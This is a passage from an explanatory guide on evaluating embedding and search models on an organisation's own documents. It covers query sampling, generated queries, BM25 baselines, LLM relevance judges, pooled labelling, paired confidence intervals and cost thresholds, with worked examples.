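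The effects of separate stages may not add up to their combined effect. Index loss may be serious without a reranker and even more serious with one, if the reranker would have moved the missing documents to the top. It may also hardly matter, if those documents would never have reached the final five results. A sensible test starts from the configuration the company intends to use and changes one setting at a time.

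#### Repeating the test

A service can change without any action by its customers. MongoDB lists "automatic model updates and improvements" among the benefits of its shared embedding service, but doesn't specify whether this affects models that customers already use. According to OpenAI's older documentation, the ranker setting "auto" uses the latest ranker available. Customers who want stable results can instead choose the dated version, which the current guide still lists. Pinecone may merge files and switch search methods in the background even if the model stays the same.

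A company can detect such changes by running the same queries on the same documents every week or month. It should save the full result lists, because two different lists can have the same score. Running the queries twice on the first day shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If they later differ by more than that, something in the service has probably changed, but the company can't tell what from the lists alone.

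If customers can read the stored vectors, a simple check can narrow down the cause of a change in search results. The tester adds a fresh copy of an old document and compares its vector with the original's. If the two are practically identical, the model still embeds that text the same way, and the cause is more likely to be the index, the ranker or the way the service handles queries. If they differ clearly, the collection now contains vectors from two versions of the model, and it is safest to re-embed all the documents before measuring anything else.

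## How can an organisation compare models fairly on its own documents?

A fair local comparison needs a few hundred of the organisation's own queries, a fixed copy of its documents, and relevance labels that treat every model alike. The labels used to be the main expense, but a language model can now supply most of them. Nelson and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, paid about $800 for the labels behind a comparison of 62 search configurations. The test has nine steps:

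1. State the decision, including how much better a more expensive model would have to be.
2. Sample real queries and set some aside for tuning.
3. Fix the documents and the way they are split into passages.
4. Add BM25 as a baseline.
5. Set up each model as its documentation recommends.
6. Give every model the same number of tuning attempts, using only the queries set aside.
7. Label the documents that the models return.
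8. Calculate a paired interval for each difference that matters.
9. Weigh the difference against cost, speed and licence.

### The decision and the size of the test

The right metric depends on how the results will be used. Recall@10 suits a chatbot that reads ten passages, while nDCG@10 or reciprocal rank suits staff who read the results themselves. Licences and data-protection rules can eliminate some models, so it makes sense to check them before testing.

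Before it sees any scores, the company should also write down the smallest gain worth paying for, because it is easy to choose a threshold that suits a favourite model once the scores are known. That gain determines how many queries the test needs. If the per-query difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.25, as in earlier examples, about 270 queries give a margin of error of 3 points, and 600 give a margin of 2.

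### Sampling real queries

A random sample from the search log is the best source of test queries, because it keeps common subjects common in the test. A few subjects can account for many of the queries. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, collected 322 queries from 89 students for a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. Of the 165 queries that a page on the site could answer, a quarter needed the academic calendar. Returning the same five popular pages for every query would have included the right page 54.5% of the time, the same as the best of the three search set-ups they tested. Kucia and Gawlik picked those five pages with hindsight, so the figure overstates how well such a list would do in practice, but a fixed list is a simple baseline for any company whose users mostly ask about a few things.

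The other 157 queries had no single page that answered them. They needed personal or live information, or were too vague. Recall and nDCG are undefined for such queries, so the average has to exclude these queries. They are still worth keeping as a separate test of whether a chatbot replies that it has no answer.

The queries in a log also reflect the old search engine, and people may type differently once the search improves. Fernandes and colleagues took 46 frequent queries from a year of searches at Brazil's audit court, where the existing engine worked much like BM25 and people mostly typed keywords. They rewrote some as fuller phrases, and a company can likewise test both forms. In Nelson and colleagues' test, cutting queries down to keywords hurt embedding models more than systems that also used BM25, and adding instructions about the format of the answer lowered every system's score.

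If there are too many queries to label, grouping them by subject helps. The company labels a few from each group and weights them by the group's size. The weights $w_i$ cost some precision, because the sample is then worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted queries. If 100 of 300 queries have a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 1, the test is about as precise as one with 600²/1,800 = 200 queries.

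### Generated queries

A company without a search log can have a language model write queries about its documents. Hong, Troynikov and colleagues (2025) describe a careful way to do this in *Generative Benchmarking*. Most of them work at Chroma, which sells a vector database, and one works at Weights & Biases, whose support chatbot supplied the paper's real queries.

The researchers first filtered out documents that users were unlikely to ask a support chatbot about, such as news of a start-up's funding round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether each document was relevant to users, complete enough to answer a question, and likely to match what users want. The researchers kept documents that passed at least two of these checks, which reduced the set from 13,319 to 8,490. They had rewritten the criteria five times to bring Claude's judgements closer to their own labels on 250 documents, which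 raised agreement from 46% to 75%. Claude then wrote one query per document, guided by a description of the product and some real queries as examples.

To check the result, Hong and colleagues compared four embedding models on the generated queries and on 560 real ones that had an answer in the documentation. Scores are multiplied by 100:

| | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | nDCG@10, real | nDCG@10, generated |
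|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 67.0 | 67.9 | 40.2 | 51.2 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 55.2 | 60.2 | 35.6 | 45.4 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 34.1 | 38.9 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 43.9 | 53.0 | 28.2 | 39.7 |

The same two models rank highest on the generated queries as on the real ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the last two swap places on nDCG@10 and say that their scores are close, but this is true only on the generated queries. On real ones, Jina's model leads by 5.9 points of nDCG@10 and 7.2 points of Recall@10, so a company that relied on generated queries would have missed a substantial difference. None of the four models is Chroma's own, so Chroma had no obvious reason to favour one, though it benefits if developers believe such tests are easy. The evidence on real use also comes from a single company.

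Queries written without examples are probably less realistic. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions with its default settings. These averaged 15.7 words and covered 165 pages, while the students' queries averaged 6.8 words and covered 53 pages. All three search set-ups used the same embedding model, BGE-M3. On generated questions, adding BM25 raised the share with the right page in the first five results from 84.9% to 89.6%. On real queries, the share fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, and the time per query rose from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds. The drop was three queries out of 165, so it is safer to conclude that the benefit did not appear on real queries than that the ranking reversed, as Kucia and Gawlik describe it.

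*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) warns that generated queries may also favour systems built on the language model that wrote them. Using a generator unrelated to the models in the test therefore seems wise. Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, review ways to measure how closely artificial queries resemble real ones, and have released software for the most common measures.

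Generated queries are most useful for tuning and for finding parts of the collection that a system can't search at all. Kucia and Gawlik recommend adding 50 to 100 real queries before launch. That is enough to notice that real queries are short or repetitive, but the margin of 5 to 7 points is too wide to choose between two good models.

### Documents, baseline and settings

Every model should search the same copy of the documents, split into the same passages, with the same titles and other fields attached. In the Brazilian test, Fernandes and colleagues included each document's summary for the two Qwen3 models but gave the OpenAI and Google models only the main text. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.307 on nDCG@10 and Google's gemini-embedding-001 scored 0.269, a gap of 3.8 points. Adding the summary raised BM25's score by 2.9 to 4.3 points, so the summary could explain the whole gap. This didn't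 harm their study, which needed a variety of systems to test relevance labels and wasn't meant to choose a model.

BM25 needs the same care. With summaries included, it scored between 0.335 and 0.388 in that test across four pairs of settings, always above the best embedding model's score. With only the main text, the worst pair scored 0.292, which would have made Qwen3-Embedding-4B look better. The embedding models may be stronger than these scores suggest, because BM25 and older neural models supplied most of the documents the auditors judged. The margin of error is also wide, with only 46 queries. Still, it would be rash to assume that a new embedding model beats a well-tuned BM25 on specialised documents.

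Using the best of BM25's four scores as the baseline would be unfair, because BM25 would get four attempts and each embedding model only one. A company could instead try three settings for BM25 and three query instructions for each embedding model on 100 tuning queries, then run only the best option for each on the test queries. A hundred queries are too few to distinguish settings that perform almost equally, so keeping the documented default is sensible unless another setting is clearly better.

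An organisation should set prefixes, query modes and rescaling according to each model's documentation. If it has a fixed storage budget, it should compare models at equal vector length. Otherwise, it should test each model at the vector length it would use in practice.

### Labelling only what the systems return

Nelson and colleagues' method suits a company that expects to test new models every few months. The evaluators pool each system's first 100 documents for each query. GPT-4.1 then reads each query with one document at a time, writes a reason of at most two lines and assigns a grade of 0, 1 or 2. Every system is scored with the same labels. When another system arrives, the judge reads only the documents that no earlier system returned. If $R_i(q)$ is the set of results from system $i$ for query $q$, the number of new judgements for system $N+1$ is

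$$\sum_q\left|R_{N+1}(q)\setminus\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}R_i(q)\right|.$$

Nelson and colleagues tested this on four datasets that already had human labels. They used the same 11 systems as in their test of missing labels, and the last row of the table gives the results of that test:

| | FiQA | Natural Questions | FinRAGBench-V | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Finance questions | General questions | Financial documents with tables and figures | Pandemic research |
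| Queries | 648 | 500 | 536 | 50 |
| Judgements, each system separately | 712,800 | 550,000 | 589,600 | 55,000 |
| Judgements, pooled | 249,865 | 188,903 | 192,783 | 18,870 |
| Rank correlation with human labels, nDCG@10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Rank correlation with human labels, Recall@100 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Pairs of systems that changed order because of missing labels | 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

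On FiQA, judging 11 systems separately would take 11 × 648 × 100 = 712,800 judgements. The systems returned many of the same documents, so the pool needed only 249,865, or 65% fewer. At the price Nelson and colleagues paid in their project, about a tenth of a cent per judgement, pooling would reduce the cost from roughly $740 to $260. A company that only cares about the first ten results could judge those alone, which would take at most 71,280 judgements.

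Judging the new documents necessarily prevents all 19 changes of order in the last row, because Nelson and colleagues counted the changes against the complete pool. The more informative result is how large the problem would be without the extra judgements.

New labels can also change the scores of systems already in the test. Suppose model A ranks the only known relevant document first on one query and second on another, while model B ranks it third and first:

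| nDCG@10 | Query 1 | Query 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.815 |
| B, before | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| A, after | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.622 |
| B, after | 0.307 | 1.000 | 0.653 |

Between the two measurements, a third system finds another relevant document for query 1 that A and B both missed. Their scores on that query fall by the same proportion, so A still beats B there, but by a smaller margin, and B now has the higher average. Nelson and colleagues looked for such reversals by adding their 11 systems in 500 random orders on each dataset. They found none on Natural Questions or TREC-COVID. On the other two datasets, every reversal involved systems whose final scores differed by less than 0.001. Differences that small probably wouldn't change which system an organisation buys.

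They then used the method to choose a search system for a chatbot that answers questions about financial news from a collection of about 300,000 pages. They started with five systems and reached 62 configurations in four weeks by varying the embedding model, the vector length, the wording of the queries and the use of BM25. Pooling required 766,350 judgements instead of 3.77 million. The five best configurations all combined an embedding model with BM25.

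However, only 27 of the 303 queries in that project came from real users. Language models wrote 226, and the other 50 followed a template for the latest news about a company or person. Given the Warsaw test's results with generated queries, the finding that BM25 helps is worth checking again on queries from real users.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Agreement with human labels was weakest on TREC-COVID, which biomedical experts labelled. A general-purpose model may well miss distinctions that matter to specialists. But TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so the human ranking is uncertain too, and a correlation of 0.69 across 11 systems has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The result gives a company with legal or medical documents a reason to check the judge, but it doesn't prove that the judge fails.

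Nelson and colleagues also shortened vectors to 256 numbers wherever a model supported it. Their results validate the labelling method, but they don't show how the models would rank at full length. In the news project, longer vectors raised mean average precision by 2.9 points on average for embedding models alone and by 1.2 points for embedding models combined with BM25.

An LLM judge may also favour models that rank documents as it would. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) reordered BM25's first 100 results on DL19, once by the human labels and once with a reranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. By human labels, the first ordering scored 0.892 and the reranker 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947. Any judge that disagreed with the original assessors would produce some of this reversal, because the first ordering is perfect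 only by their labels. Two other rerankers were 5.8 points apart by human labels but did not differ significantly when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge.

These were rerankers. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for embedding models, and it may be small. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, estimated that GPT-4's labels gave systems based on GPT models an extra 3.2 points of mean average precision on one collection. They estimated 1.8 points for nDCG, which could be due to chance. But many of the differences a company wants to measure are no larger than 2 or 3 points.

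Checking one language model's labels with a second is less reliable than it seems, because both can make the same mistakes. In the Brazilian test, the language models' labels agreed much more closely with one another than with the auditors'. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, every pair of language-model labellings scored at least 0.63, while agreement between a language model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. Asking the model for a reason before the grade is an easy improvement. When the models gave reasons first, all three models' labels ranked the 15 search systems on nDCG@10 in nearly the same order as the auditors' averaged labels did, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.90. The lowest τ without reasons was 0.81.

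People should label at least a sample, without seeing the judge's grades or which model found each document. The most useful documents to check are those that only one of the two models ranked in its top ten, because a wrong label on a shared document affects both models. If people reject 10% of the documents that the judge accepted from model A and 25% of those it accepted from model B, the judge's errors favour B and the scores need correcting. In the Brazilian project, four auditors each labelled up to 812 pairs in about a month, so a sample of 200 should be manageable for one or two specialists.

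### Paired intervals with several models

*When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) is a good example of how to report differences. It gives a paired bootstrap interval for each difference, based on 10,000 resamples of the queries, and corrects for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It also comes with the score for every query.

This method uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two systems were really equal. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Each would count as significant alone, but the smallest is above 0.05/3 = 0.017, so the procedure stops there and none counts as significant. A company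 can avoid most of this correction by naming one main comparison in advance, such as its current model against the strongest candidate.

### Is the better model worth its price?

When a test can't distinguish two options, the one that is cheaper to run is the obvious choice. Nelson and colleagues chose this way for the news chatbot. Their best configuration used vectors of 768 numbers and had a mean average precision of 0.461. With 256 numbers, the same model scored 0.459, and they chose the shorter vectors, which take a third of the space. They gave no confidence interval for this gap, but even if the per-query difference between the two versions' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, confirming a gap of 0.002 would take about 9,600 queries.

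An organisation should measure speed separately, including the slowest responses. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* reports that one query in twenty took at least 575 milliseconds through a commercial API, about two and a half times the median. For open models, the slowest responses took hardly longer than the typical ones. The organisation should run this test from its own servers, since the delay depends partly on the network.

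When the better model does cost more, the gain has to be worth the money. Suppose a company's staff run 300,000 searches a year. Model A costs $6,000 a year more than model B, and the company estimates that it saves 50 cents of staff time whenever a search that would have failed puts the right passage in the first five results. A then pays for itself only if it raises the success rate by more than

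$$d^{*}=\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{searches}\times\text{value of a success}}=\frac{6{,}000}{300{,}000\times 0.50}=0.04,$$

or 4 points.

The company tests both models on 1,000 real queries. A succeeds where B fails on 37 of them, B succeeds where A fails on 19, and the two do equally well on the other 944. A's lead is (37 − 19)/1,000 = 1.8 points, with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.056-0.018^2}{1{,}000}}=0.015,$$

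so the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.3 points. A is better, but the whole interval lies below 4 points. Even at the top of the interval, A would save about $4,900 a year, less than its extra cost, so the company should buy B.

With 200 queries and the same proportions, the interval would have run from −1.5 to 5.1 points. It would have included both zero and the 4-point threshold, so the company couldn't have told whether A was worth the price.

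The threshold also depends on the company's other estimates, of which the value of a success is the least certain. With the same 1,000 queries and the same extra cost, different estimates lead to different decisions:

| Searches per year | Value of a success | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $0.50 | 4 points | Buy B |
| 300,000 | $1.00 | 2 points | Unclear; test more queries |
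| 6 million | $0.50 | 0.2 points | Buy A |

If the result is unclear, adding more queries usually costs little compared with the purchase, at least when a language model does most of the labelling. If no more real queries are available, B is the more cautious choice. The company should count the cost of switching models later, since it would have to embed all its documents again.

### What to publish

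An organisation that publishes its test should include what would make a vendor's comparison checkable, such as model versions, settings, the number of tuning attempts and the results for every query. A local test needs a few more items, as far as contracts and the confidentiality of the documents allow:

- the source and dates of the queries, how many were generated, and how many had no answer
- the documents or a description of them, with the code that split them into passages
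- the settings for BM25, and the queries used for tuning
- the relevance labels, the judge's version and prompt, and its agreement with people on the sample they checked
- the paired intervals, and the threshold chosen before the test
- the prices and response times, with the date of measurement
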